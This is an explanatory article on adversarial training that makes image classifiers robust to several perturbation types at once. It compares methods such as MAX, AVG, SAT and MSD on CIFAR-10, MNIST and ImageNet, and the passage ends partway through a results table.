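# Adversarial training for robustness against several perturbation types at once

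## What is robustness to a union of perturbation types?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Images are the best-studied case. A neural network may recognise a black swan in a photograph but miss it in an altered copy that people can't tell from the original. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns to correctly label adversarial examples created throughout training. Models trained this way resist the kind of change they were trained on but often fail against other kinds, which an attacker is free to use.

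A perturbation type is a family of allowed changes to an input, such as faint noise over the whole picture or a small rotation. When the goal is robustness to a union of perturbation types, the attacker may pick any one change from any of the listed types for each image. The model counts as robust on that image only if its answer stays correct under all of these changes. A perturbation type, its size limit and an assumption about what the attacker knows together make up a threat model. In most of this research, the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights.

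### Norms, balls and radii

Researchers define most perturbation types by a norm, which measures the size of a change. A colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, which here range from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is the list of changes to those numbers. The L-infinity norm of δ is the largest absolute change to any one number. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An Lp ball is the set of all perturbations whose Lp norm is at most a fixed radius ε (epsilon).

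Attacks tend to look different under each norm. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can change every pixel but none by much, and the result resembles very faint grain over the image. An L1 limit caps the total change, so the attacker can turn a few dots from black to white and leave the rest of the picture as it was. L2 sits between the two. It squares the change to each pixel, so large individual changes count disproportionately towards the limit, and one can picture an L2 attack as a soft smudge over the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier.

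The most common test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The usual radii are 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight of those steps. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) uses the same radii. As four simple changes show, none of the three balls contains the other two, so there is no largest ball that training could use to cover them all.

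| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L-infinity length (limit 0.031) | L2 length (limit 0.5) | L1 length (limit 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Every value moves by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.50 | 27.6 |
| One value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Twelve values move by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

In the top row, every value changes by the full L-infinity limit of 8/255. The L2 length of this change is √3,072 × 8/255, about 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 limit. Its L1 length is 3,072 × 8/255, about 96, or eight times the L1 limit. The L-infinity ball therefore fits inside neither of the others. The next two changes are within the L2 limit, but the one spread evenly over all values exceeds the L1 limit, and the one concentrated on a single value exceeds the L-infinity limit. Flipping twelve values from one extreme to the other stays within the L1 limit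 but exceeds the other two. Croce and Hein show that, in general, neither the L1 ball nor the L-infinity ball contains the other as long as the L1 radius is between the L-infinity radius and d times that radius, where d is the number of values. Here that range is 0.031 to 96.38, and the L1 radius of 12 is well inside it.

Some changes that look harmless to a person fall outside any Lp ball of a sensible size. For example, shifting an image sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but the numerical change can be huge. If a CIFAR-sized image is black on the left and white on the right, the shift flips a whole column of 32 pixels. This changes 96 values, giving the perturbation an L1 norm of 96 and an L2 norm of 9.8. Researchers therefore treat small rotations and translations as a separate perturbation type. Experiments in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) showed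 that these changes alone can significantly degrade accuracy. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) study them alongside Lp balls, using shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees.

Newer models still have this weakness. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a one-pixel translation significantly changed state-of-the-art models' representations of about 40% of test images. They reduced the rate at which a one-pixel shift could fool a model to below 5% by selecting a crop of the image at prediction time, which lowered accuracy by 1%.

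### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast adversarial training in the form on which the later multi-type methods build. Let x be an image with label y, θ the model's parameters, S the set of allowed changes, and L the loss, a number that is large when the model is confidently wrong. Training looks for

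$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. The set S of allowed changes doesn't have to be a single ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses a union of balls instead. This barely changes the formula, but it makes the inner search harder because the attacker has to explore several regions of very different shape.

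For a deep network the inner problem is too irregular to solve exactly. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats two moves. It takes a step v in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and if the step leaves the allowed set it projects back to the nearest point inside:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = P_S\big(\delta^{(t)} + v(\delta^{(t)})\big).$$

For an L-infinity ball, the step adds a fixed amount to each value or subtracts it, depending on the sign of the gradient, and the projection clips each total change to between −ε and ε. Suppose the step size is 2/255 and the radius ε is 8/255. A value that is 7/255 above the original would move to 9/255 above it, and the clip brings it back to 8/255. For L2, the step follows the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length. For L1, the steepest direction changes only the value with the largest gradient, so the attack is slow.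 Tramèr and Boneh instead spread each L1 step over a chosen fraction of the values, those with the largest gradients, which made the attack efficient enough to use in training.

Once PGD has produced an altered image, the trainer updates the parameters on it as if it were an ordinary training image. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the inner maximum is exact, because the gradient of the maximum then equals the gradient of the loss at the maximising change. PGD does not find the exact maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply, as Maini and colleagues acknowledge, but the method works well in practice.

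Mądry and colleagues gave some evidence for why adversarial training with PGD works. For each of ten images, five from CIFAR-10 and five from the handwritten digits of MNIST, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points. They found many separate maxima with nearly the same loss, and conjectured that an attacker with access only to gradients would not do much better than PGD. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, their best CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy and their best MNIST model kept more than 89%.

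Gradient masking occurs when a model looks robust because its gradients don't guide an attack to the adversarial inputs that exist within the allowed set. An attack that doesn't use gradients may then succeed where a gradient-based attack fails.

Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained on MNIST against L-infinity noise had learned first-layer filters that output zero until a pixel's brightness passes the L-infinity radius. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an attacker with an L1 or L2 budget can break the model by pushing a few of them over that threshold. But the gradient is exactly zero below the threshold, which gives PGD no direction for changing those pixels. The network therefore kept high accuracy against L1 and L2 versions of PGD but failed against attacks that use only the model's decisions. A single weak attack, as PGD was here, can inflate the score for the whole union, so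 later work relies on standard suites of varied attacks.

### Union risk and average risk

With several types in play, a single robust accuracy no longer describes a model. Tramèr and Boneh define two summaries. For a classifier f and one set S of allowed changes, the adversarial risk is the expected share of inputs on which some allowed change causes an error:

$$R(f;S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r \in S} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+r) \neq y\}\Big].$$

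For n types with sets S₁, …, Sₙ, the union risk and the average risk are

$$R_{\max} = R\Big(f;\, \bigcup_i S_i\Big), \qquad R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(f;S_i).$$

(For a rotation, x + r stands for the rotated image, not for literal addition.) Union accuracy and average accuracy are one minus these risks. Union risk is never below average risk, because an image that is misclassified under only one of the n perturbation types counts as a full error in union risk but as 1/n of an error in average risk. Tramèr and Boneh consider the average the clearest measure of how types trade off against each other, and the union the more natural measure for security, since an attacker needs only one type to succeed. They also built a training method on each, MAX for the union and AVG for the average.

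Average accuracy and union accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a model is tested on ten images under three attacks, and it classifies six correctly under the first, seven under the second and five under the third. The average accuracy is (6 + 7 + 5)/30, or 60%, regardless of which images fail, but the union accuracy depends on how the failures overlap. It is at most 50%, because the third attack alone causes five errors, and it reaches 50% if the five images that withstand the third attack also withstand the other two. It can also be 0%, because the attacks cause twelve errors in total, enough to cover all ten images. This happens if, for example, the first attack succeeds on images 1 to 4, the second on 5 to 7, and the third on 1, 2 and 8 to 10. In general, union accuracy can be no higher than the lowest single robust accuracy and no lower than 100% minus the sum of the error rates (or zero,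 if that is negative).

### Why specialists do not suffice

A specialist is a model trained against a single perturbation type. Croce and Hein trained separate ResNet-18 models, a small standard image network, on CIFAR-10, each against one of three norms, and tested each specialist under all three norms at the usual radii. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Trained against | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average | Union |
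|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 38.0 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 40.5 | 20.9 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 48.8 | 22.1 |

The L-infinity specialist does fairly well against L-infinity attacks and has an average accuracy of 38.0%, yet about fifteen images in sixteen fall to at least one attack. Nearly all of these failures come from L1 attacks. The L1 specialist is weakest against L-infinity attacks. Robustness to L2 attacks comes largely without training on them, since the L-infinity and L1 specialists still reach 59.7% and 64.9%, against 68.7% for the L2 specialist. The L2 specialist's union accuracy is lower than its accuracy against any single attack type, so for each type, some images that survive it must fall to another.

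A larger network helps only a little where the gap is widest. With a WideResNet-28-10, the three union accuracies rise to 9.1%, 31.3% and 30.7%. Croce and Hein also tested a much bigger network that had been trained on extra data and was one of the most L-infinity-robust then available. It classified 65.6% of images correctly under L-infinity attacks but only 8.1% under L1 attacks, and its union accuracy was also 8.1%. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 had 29.8% accuracy against L-infinity changes of radius 4/255 and 0% against L1 changes of radius 255.

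The same weakness appears with spatial changes. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model against L-infinity noise at the smaller radius of 4/255, where it reached 71.0% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could choose between that noise and a rotation with translation. Their model trained against rotation and translation alone had an average accuracy of 41.3% over the two types, but its union accuracy was zero because L-infinity noise caused it to misclassify every image.

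Training a separate classifier for each perturbation type and combining their outputs isn't safe either. Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type, may be robust to neither. If the ensemble averages its members' outputs, for instance, an attacker can choose a perturbation of the type one member isn't robust to and make that member so confidently wrong that it outweighs the other.

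### Transfer between types on ImageNet

An attacker might try more than norm-bounded changes and rotations. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested five types of perturbation on full-resolution images from 100 ImageNet classes. Besides the three norms, they used elastic deformation, which warps the image smoothly, and a JPEG attack, which limits how much the image's compressed encoding can change instead of its pixels. Each type came in six or seven sizes, for 32 attacks in all. They trained each ResNet-50 model against one attack and then tested every model against every attack.

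Robustness failed to transfer most clearly with elastic deformation. Training against larger elastic deformations generally raised accuracy against large elastic attacks but lowered it against all the other types. Strengthening a defence against one type of attack can thus leave a model more vulnerable to others than a milder defence would. L2 training was a better general-purpose choice than the more popular L-infinity training. It was slightly less accurate against L-infinity attacks but more accurate against all the other types, across the full range of sizes at which L-infinity training was useful.

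Comparisons between perturbation types depend heavily on the perturbation sizes tested. When Kang and colleagues deliberately left the small L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large L-infinity and L2 attacks out of their results, L1 appeared to be a stronger attack than L-infinity, L2 or JPEG, and training against other types appeared to give almost no protection from elastic warping. Neither pattern remained when they restored the full range of sizes. A claim about whether robustness transfers, if based on one radius per type, may therefore reflect the choice of radii more than the types themselves. The CIFAR-10 tables above have this limitation because they use one radius per norm, although the drop from 48.1% to 6.3% is large enough to make the outcome clear at those radii.

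Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured this transfer in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. For each attack, they added up a model's accuracy at six attack sizes and divided by the best result from adversarial training against that attack, so that 100 means the model did as well as one trained against it. They then averaged the scores over six types that the models had not trained on (L1, elastic, JPEG, and adversarial versions of fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise). An undefended model averaged 14.0. L-infinity training at a radius of 4 (out of 255) raised the average to 42.3, and the model scored 72.1 against L-infinity itself. At a radius of 16, the L-infinity score rose to 89.1, but the average over the other types fell to 37.5, and at 32 it fell to 31.8. An evaluator who tested only L-infinity attacks would have ranked the models trained at 16 and 32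 well above the one trained at 4. The best L2-trained model averaged 50.7 over the six types, while models trained on the attack being tested scored above 80.

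## How are models trained against several attacks at once?

A model trained against only one perturbation type fails against others, so the natural remedy is to train with attacks of every type. No single run of PGD searches the perturbation balls of all the types, so trainers approximate the worst case over the union of the balls. Four methods for this recur in the literature: MAX, AVG, SAT and MSD.

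### Combining separate attacks

MAX and AVG, which Tramèr and Boneh built for union and average accuracy, both begin by running a separate attack for each norm. Let δₚ be the perturbation that the attack finds inside the Lp ball for an image x with label y. MAX compares the three losses and updates the model only on the altered image with the highest one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p \in \{1,2,\infty\}} L(\theta, x+\delta_p, y)\Big].$$

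AVG updates the model on all three altered images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{p \in \{1,2,\infty\}} L(\theta, x+\delta_p, y)\Big].$$

Suppose the L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks on a photograph of a frog produce losses of 0.4, 0.3 and 1.7. MAX trains on the L1 version alone, while AVG trains on all three, with a mean loss of 0.8. If the L-infinity version of the next photograph in the batch has the highest loss, MAX trains on that version instead. AVG has the practical advantage of using every attack that has been computed. MAX discards all but the worst attack, even when another produces nearly the same loss.

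MAX and AVG both take about three times as long as training against one norm, because they run three attacks per image. Croce and Hein timed them on a ResNet-18 with ten attack steps per norm. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training set (an epoch) took 151 seconds for L-infinity training, 466 seconds for MAX and 479 seconds for AVG. Training time also grows with each perturbation type added.

Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) avoids the extra computation by drawing one norm at random for each batch and running only that attack. Croce and Hein credit the method to Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) and measured its training time at 161 seconds per epoch. If the draw is uniform, the expected loss on a batch equals the AVG loss for the same model, so one can think of SAT as a noisier version of AVG that needs a third of the computation.

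### The steepest step under each norm

The fourth method, MSD, works inside the attack, so it helps to see what a single attack step does. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. A step v changes the loss by roughly the inner product of v and g, and the steepest step for a norm is the one that makes this product largest among all steps of length at most α in that norm:

$$v_p = \arg\max_{\|v\|_p \le \alpha} v^{\top} g.$$

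For example, an image with only three values might have the gradient g = (4, −2, 1). As in PGD, the L-infinity step follows the signs of the gradient, the L2 step follows the gradient divided by its length (√21, or about 4.58), and the L1 step uses its whole budget on the value with the largest gradient.

| Norm | Steepest step | First-order gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | α × (1, −1, 1) | (4 + 2 + 1)α = 7α |
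| L2 | α × (0.87, −0.44, 0.22) | √21 α ≈ 4.58α |
| L1 | α × (1, 0, 0) | 4α |

Plain steepest ascent is slow for the L1 norm, as the L1 row shows. Ten steps can change at most ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, but a perturbation that uses the full L1 radius of 12 has to change at least twelve, because no value can change by more than 1.

Tramèr and Boneh's faster L1 attack is Sparse L1 Descent, or SLIDE. Each step changes every value whose gradient magnitude is above a chosen percentile q, all by the same amount. In the three-value example, keeping the top two gives the step α × (½, −½, 0). Its first-order gain is 3α, less than the 4α of the plain step, but the first-order estimate only holds for small moves, and spreading the budget over many values reaches a good perturbation in far fewer steps. SLIDE also ignores any fully dark or fully bright value that the gradient would push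 further out. After each step, it projects the perturbation back into the L1 ball by shrinking all the changes by the same amount and setting the smallest to zero.

When trained against SLIDE with q fixed, the model overfitted to that degree of sparsity and didn't become robust to L1 attacks in general. Tramèr and Boneh therefore drew q at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack, which on CIFAR-10 means changing between about 15 and about 614 values per step. They also doubled the number of steps from ten to twenty. To test SLIDE's strength, they compared it with EAD, a slower attack that solves an optimisation problem for each image. Their MAX-trained CIFAR-10 model kept 63.1% accuracy under SLIDE and 63.0% under EAD. The gap was a little wider for the L-infinity specialist, which kept 19.4% under SLIDE and 17.6% under EAD.

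### Choosing a norm at every step

Maini and colleagues objected that MAX and AVG run each attack independently. An L1 attack never leaves the L1 ball, even when a short L-infinity step would reach a better perturbation. This wouldn't matter if every attack found the maximum loss in its ball, because the highest of the three would be the maximum over the union. Real attacks fall short of the maximum, so a search that can move between balls might do better.

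Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single perturbation. At each step it computes one gradient and forms three candidates, one per norm, each projected into its own ball:

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = P_p\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big) \quad \text{for } p \in \{1, 2, \infty\}.$$

MSD then runs the model on the three candidates and starts the next step from the one with the highest loss. Each candidate lies in one of the balls, so the final perturbation always lies in their union. The three candidates share one gradient computation, which is the slowest part, so MSD takes about twice as long as single-norm training. Croce and Hein measured 306 seconds per epoch.

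Which norm's step raises the loss most depends heavily on the step sizes. With the gradient (4, −2, 1) and equal step sizes, the first-order increases for L-infinity, L2 and L1 are in the ratio 7 to 4.58 to 4. L-infinity would give the largest increase for any gradient with more than one non-zero entry, at least before projection. In practice, though, the step sizes differ between norms.

| Step sizes (L-infinity, L2, L1) | L-infinity gain | L2 gain | L1 gain | Winner |
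|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.40 | L-infinity |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.80 | L2 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.20 | L1 |

For CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used step sizes of 0.003, 0.02 and 1.0. If all 3,072 entries of the gradient have the same size c, the three gains are about 9.2c, 1.1c and 1.0c, and L-infinity wins easily. If the whole gradient sits in one entry, they are 0.003c, 0.02c and 1.0c, and L1 wins. The L2 step can't win in either case, nor in any case between them. The square of the L2 norm of g is never larger than the product of its L1 and L-infinity norms, and with these step sizes it follows that the L2 gain is at most 0.37 times the larger of the other two. (MSD compares actual losses after projection, so an L2 step could still win now and then.)

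Projection also undoes progress when the attack switches norms. Suppose the attack has moved every value by 8/255, the L-infinity limit, and then tries an L1 step. The perturbation has an L1 length of about 96, and projecting it onto an L1 ball of radius 12 reduces most of the changes to about 1/255. The L1 candidate therefore loses most of the earlier perturbation and will probably have the lower loss.

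When a model trained with MSD became too robust to one norm at the expense of another, Maini and colleagues could correct the balance by changing the relative step sizes. The same adjustment didn't help with MAX or AVG, where a step size affects how well each separate attack searches but not how the attacks compare at each step.

### The case for MSD

Maini and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet-18 and radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for L-infinity, L2 and L1. For MNIST, they used a small convolutional network and radii of 0.3, 2 and 10, in the same order. They tested each model on 1,000 images with a broad set of attacks, including some that used no gradients, and restarted most of the attacks ten times from random points. All results are percentages.

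| Data and method | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10, AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-10, MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |
| MNIST, MAX | 98.6 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| MNIST, AVG | 99.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| MNIST, MSD | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |

MSD had the highest union accuracy on both datasets, leading by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.3 on MNIST. MAX and AVG ranked in opposite order on the two datasets, and each had low accuracy against one norm, which reduced its union accuracy. On CIFAR-10, MAX trailed MSD most against L1 attacks, by nearly fourteen points. On MNIST, AVG failed against L1 attacks, mainly because of those that use no gradients.

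MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues trained each method for 15 epochs with all 24 combinations of four L1, two L2 and three L-infinity step sizes, then tested the resulting models with one PGD attack per norm and one gradient-free L1 attack. MSD exceeded 50% union accuracy in about 40% of its runs. MAX exceeded 40% union accuracy in only a tenth of its runs, and AVG was even more sensitive to the step sizes. Nearly all the models exceeded 50% against the gradient-based attacks alone, so the failures came largely from gradient masking.

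The MAX and AVG figures in the table come from models that needed a good deal of adjustment. For MNIST, Maini and colleagues trained both with an L1 radius of 12, rather than the test radius of 10, to stop L-infinity robustness from dominating. They also strengthened the L1 attack for MAX and stopped its training after four epochs, because further training made the model favour L-infinity robustness. For CIFAR-10, they cut the L2 training radius from 0.5 to 0.3. They trained MSD with the same radii they used to test it.

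### Retraining from scratch

Two years later Croce and Hein trained models with all the methods again on CIFAR-10, starting from random weights and using ten attack steps for each method. They tested the models with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The L2 and L1 radii were the same as before, and the L-infinity radius was 8/255, or 0.0314. They included their own method, E-AT, which alternates between L1 and L-infinity attacks and leaves out L2. The last column gives seconds per epoch, and the other figures are percentages, averaged over three runs with a ResNet-18.

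| Method | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average | Union | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 43.9 | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 42.4 | 160 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 161 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 | 479 |

MAX and MSD now tie, since the 0.1-point difference between them is far smaller than the standard deviations across runs (0.7 for MAX and 0.8 for MSD). The methods ranked in the same order on a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, but with smaller gaps: 47.4% for MAX, 46.9% for MSD, 46.4% for E-AT, 45.7% for SAT and 45.1% for AVG.

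SAT and AVG score almost the same in every column, which is unsurprising because they have the same expected loss, and SAT takes a third of the time. AVG has slightly higher clean accuracy, but the gap is within the spread between runs, so these figures give little reason to use it.

L-infinity accuracy explains most of the ranking. For every method, union accuracy is within two points of L-infinity accuracy, so nearly every image that survives the L-infinity attack also survives the other two. Raising union accuracy at these radii therefore requires training harder against L-infinity, which MAX and MSD do automatically. Croce and Hein recorded which attack MAX selected for each image and which step MSD took, and found that both methods used L-infinity most often, L1 three to four times less often, and L2 almost never. SAT and AVG give each norm an equal share of the training. Their L-infinity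 accuracy is about four or five points lower, but their L1, L2 and clean accuracy are higher, so they do no worse than MAX and MSD on average accuracy.

### Why MSD's lead disappeared

MSD led MAX by twelve points in 2020 but had no lead in 2022, partly because the later attacks were stronger. Croce and Hein tested the original MSD model and measured a union accuracy of 41.4%, compared with the earlier 47.0%. Its L2 accuracy barely changed, but its L1 accuracy fell from 53.0% to 46.5% at the same radius, which suggests that the L1 attack was better. Its L-infinity accuracy fell from 48.0% to 43.1%, though some of that drop must be due to the slightly larger radius.

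MAX's union accuracy, however, rose from 34.9% to 44.0% even though the attacks were stronger, so at least nine points must have come from better training. Retraining MSD gained only 2.5 points over the original model under the same attacks. Most likely, the 2020 MAX model was poorly trained, despite the effort that went into it, and its score was weak evidence of the method's limits.

The cause of the improvement is harder to identify because the two set-ups differ in many ways. Croce and Hein trained for 80 epochs instead of 50 and used SLIDE for the L1 attack in MAX, AVG and MSD. Maini and colleagues had used a sparser L1 step, which changed between 5 and 20 values at a time and seems to have been a poor training attack. Their L1 specialist kept 69.1% accuracy against the attack it had trained on but only 8.4% against a gradient-free L1 attack. Croce and Hein's L1 specialist, trained with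 Auto-PGD, kept 59.5% in their L1 test. A weak L1 attack could partly explain the first MAX model's low L1 score, but not fully, since AVG and MSD used the same kind of step and did well against L1.

The reduced L2 radius probably mattered little for MAX, because the L2 attack rarely produces the highest loss. It may have mattered more for AVG, which always trains on the L2 example.

An earlier comparison had already suggested that the gap depended on the set-up. Maini and colleagues trained a wide network with MSD on the smaller radii that Tramèr and Boneh had used, 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.8 for L1, with no L2 attack. MSD reached a union accuracy of 63.2%, about two points above the 61.1% of the MAX model, which Tramèr and Boneh had trained and tuned as their own method. Their AVG model reached 59.4%.

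On MNIST, by contrast, MSD's lead over MAX grew when Croce and Hein retested the original models. MSD fell from 58.4% to 48.7%, while MAX fell from 42.1% to 20.3% and AVG from 34.9% to 21.1%. These models dated from 2020, however, and MAX might again have improved with retraining. A newly trained SAT model, using 50 steps for the L1 attack, averaged 53.9% and beat all three.

The CIFAR-10 results give little support to the idea that searching across balls finds perturbations that separate attacks miss, or at least that training benefits from them. But MSD takes about two thirds as long as MAX to reach the same union accuracy.

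### Learned noise and weighted learning rates

Later refinements mostly kept the existing ways of choosing attacks and changed other parts of training. Madaan, Shin and Hwang's method, MNG-AC, combines SAT-style sampling with a learned noise generator. According to Croce and Hein, the method learns which noise to add to the training images and uses consistency regularisation, which penalises the model for giving different predictions on the clean, noisy and adversarial versions of an image. The hope is that a model that gives the same prediction for all these versions will also resist several types of attack.

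In the retraining on the WideResNet-28-10, MNG-AC had a lower union accuracy than plain SAT (43.3% against 45.7%) and took longer to train (1,500 seconds per epoch against 925). It had the highest L1 accuracy of any multi-norm method, 57.6%, but the lowest L-infinity accuracy, 43.5%, and L-infinity was again the norm that limited the union. The test may have somewhat understated how well MNG-AC can perform, because Croce and Hein ran the original code but changed the L1 radius to 12 and scaled the step size to match, and settings chosen for one radius may not suit another.

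Another line of work concerns the gap between training and test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 models that Tramèr and Boneh trained with MAX and AVG reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but their union accuracy on test images was around 60%. Tramèr and Boneh suspected that the models were memorising images because they couldn't learn features robust to both attacks. Xiao, Qin and colleagues studied this gap theoretically in *Improving Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations through the Lens of Uniform Stability* (2023). A training procedure is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the resulting model's loss on any input by at most a small amount. The smaller that amount, the smaller the expected gap between training and test loss.

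Stability bounds depend on the smoothness of the loss, which limits how quickly its gradient changes as the weights change. Xiao and colleagues showed that L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks contribute differently to smoothness, so a single learning rate doesn't suit all three equally. They weighted the learning rate according to smoothness, proved better stability bounds for the weighted version, and reported competitive results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A better bound lowers the guaranteed maximum for the gap, but the actual gap may already have been well below the old maximum, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

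### The choice of optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. Adversarial training has mostly used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients. AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, also rescales the step for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, replaces each layer's update matrix with an approximately orthogonal one, so that no direction dominates the step. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three in multi-norm training.

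Their training procedure draws one norm per batch, as SAT does, but only from L1 and L-infinity. They use L2 only for testing. The table gives union accuracy, in percent, for the best checkpoint of each run. The first five rows are for CIFAR-10. The two ViT models are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

| Model | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40.4 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
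| WideResNet-34-10 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 37.9 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 36.5 | 34.7 | 39.2 |
| ViT-B | 29.6 | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| ViT-L | 32.5 | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 20.2 | 2.5 | 16.2 |

AdamW came last in every row and nearly failed altogether on the transformers and on ImageNet. Muon avoided those failures but clearly beat SGD on only one network, the largest convolutional one, and only with early stopping. By the last epoch, the Muon-trained network's accuracy against L1 attacks had fallen from 47.7% to 11.1% and its union accuracy had collapsed too, while the SGD model still had a union accuracy of 33.3%. Yan and colleagues think that Muon may need more careful learning-rate tuning on ImageNet before anyone can draw a firm conclusion there.

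Yan and colleagues also proved that Muon limits how much a layer's weight matrix can stretch an input. The limit is roughly one divided by the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step. With their weight decay of 0.0005, the limit is about 2,000 per layer, which is far too loose to guarantee robustness on any real image. They present it as a reason for stable training rather than a robustness certificate.

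A fourth optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), did better than Muon on the two networks where both were tested. SAM computes each update at a slightly worsened copy of the weights, which favours solutions that still work well after small changes to the weights. Its union accuracy was 40.6% on the WideResNet-34-10, against 37.9% for Muon, and 28.0% on ViT-B, against 27.0%. SAM needs two gradient computations per update, but the attack takes up most of the time in adversarial training, so the increase in training time was modest. In L2 training on the WideResNet-34-10, SAM took about 18.8 hours and Muon 16.8.

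All these scores are well below the 45% to 47% that Croce and Hein reached in 2022 with a similar wide network. They used a different learning-rate schedule and a different loss, TRADES, which separates the error on clean images from the change in prediction under attack. Such details can evidently shift union accuracy by more than the choice between SGD and Muon, or between MAX and SAT.

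## How much robustness is lost when one model faces several attacks?

A union accuracy of 44% could mean that joint training sacrifices a lot of robustness, or just that the attacks are strong enough to break any model. To separate the two, Tramèr and Boneh compared each jointly trained model with the specialists for the same attacks. If robustness to one perturbation type cost nothing in robustness to another, a single model could match every specialist at its own task. Writing Rᵢ for the risk of the specialist for type i, the best possible average and union risks would be

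$$R_{\text{avg}}^{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i, \qquad R_{\max}^{\text{best}} = \max_i R_i.$$

A model's union accuracy can be at most that of the weakest specialist. This ceiling is generous, because a model can reach it only if every image that fails under an easier attack also fails under the hardest one. A model can fall short because it is less robust than a specialist, because different attacks make it fail on different images, or both. If the weakest specialist was badly trained, the ceiling is too low and the loss looks smaller than it is.

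### Losses with two perturbation types

For the comparison, Tramèr and Boneh paired L-infinity noise with either L1 noise or small rotations and translations. On CIFAR-10, they trained the wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues for about 205 epochs, with radii of 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.8 for L1. On MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs with an L-infinity radius of 0.3. The spatial attack used the worst of ten random rotations and translations during training and searched all the allowed ones during testing. The results below are percentages on 1,000 test images, and each pair of figures follows the order of the attacks in the first column.

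| Data and attacks | Specialists | MAX model, per attack | Best possible union | MAX union | AVG union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 71.0, 66.2 | 65.7, 62.5 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 59.4 |
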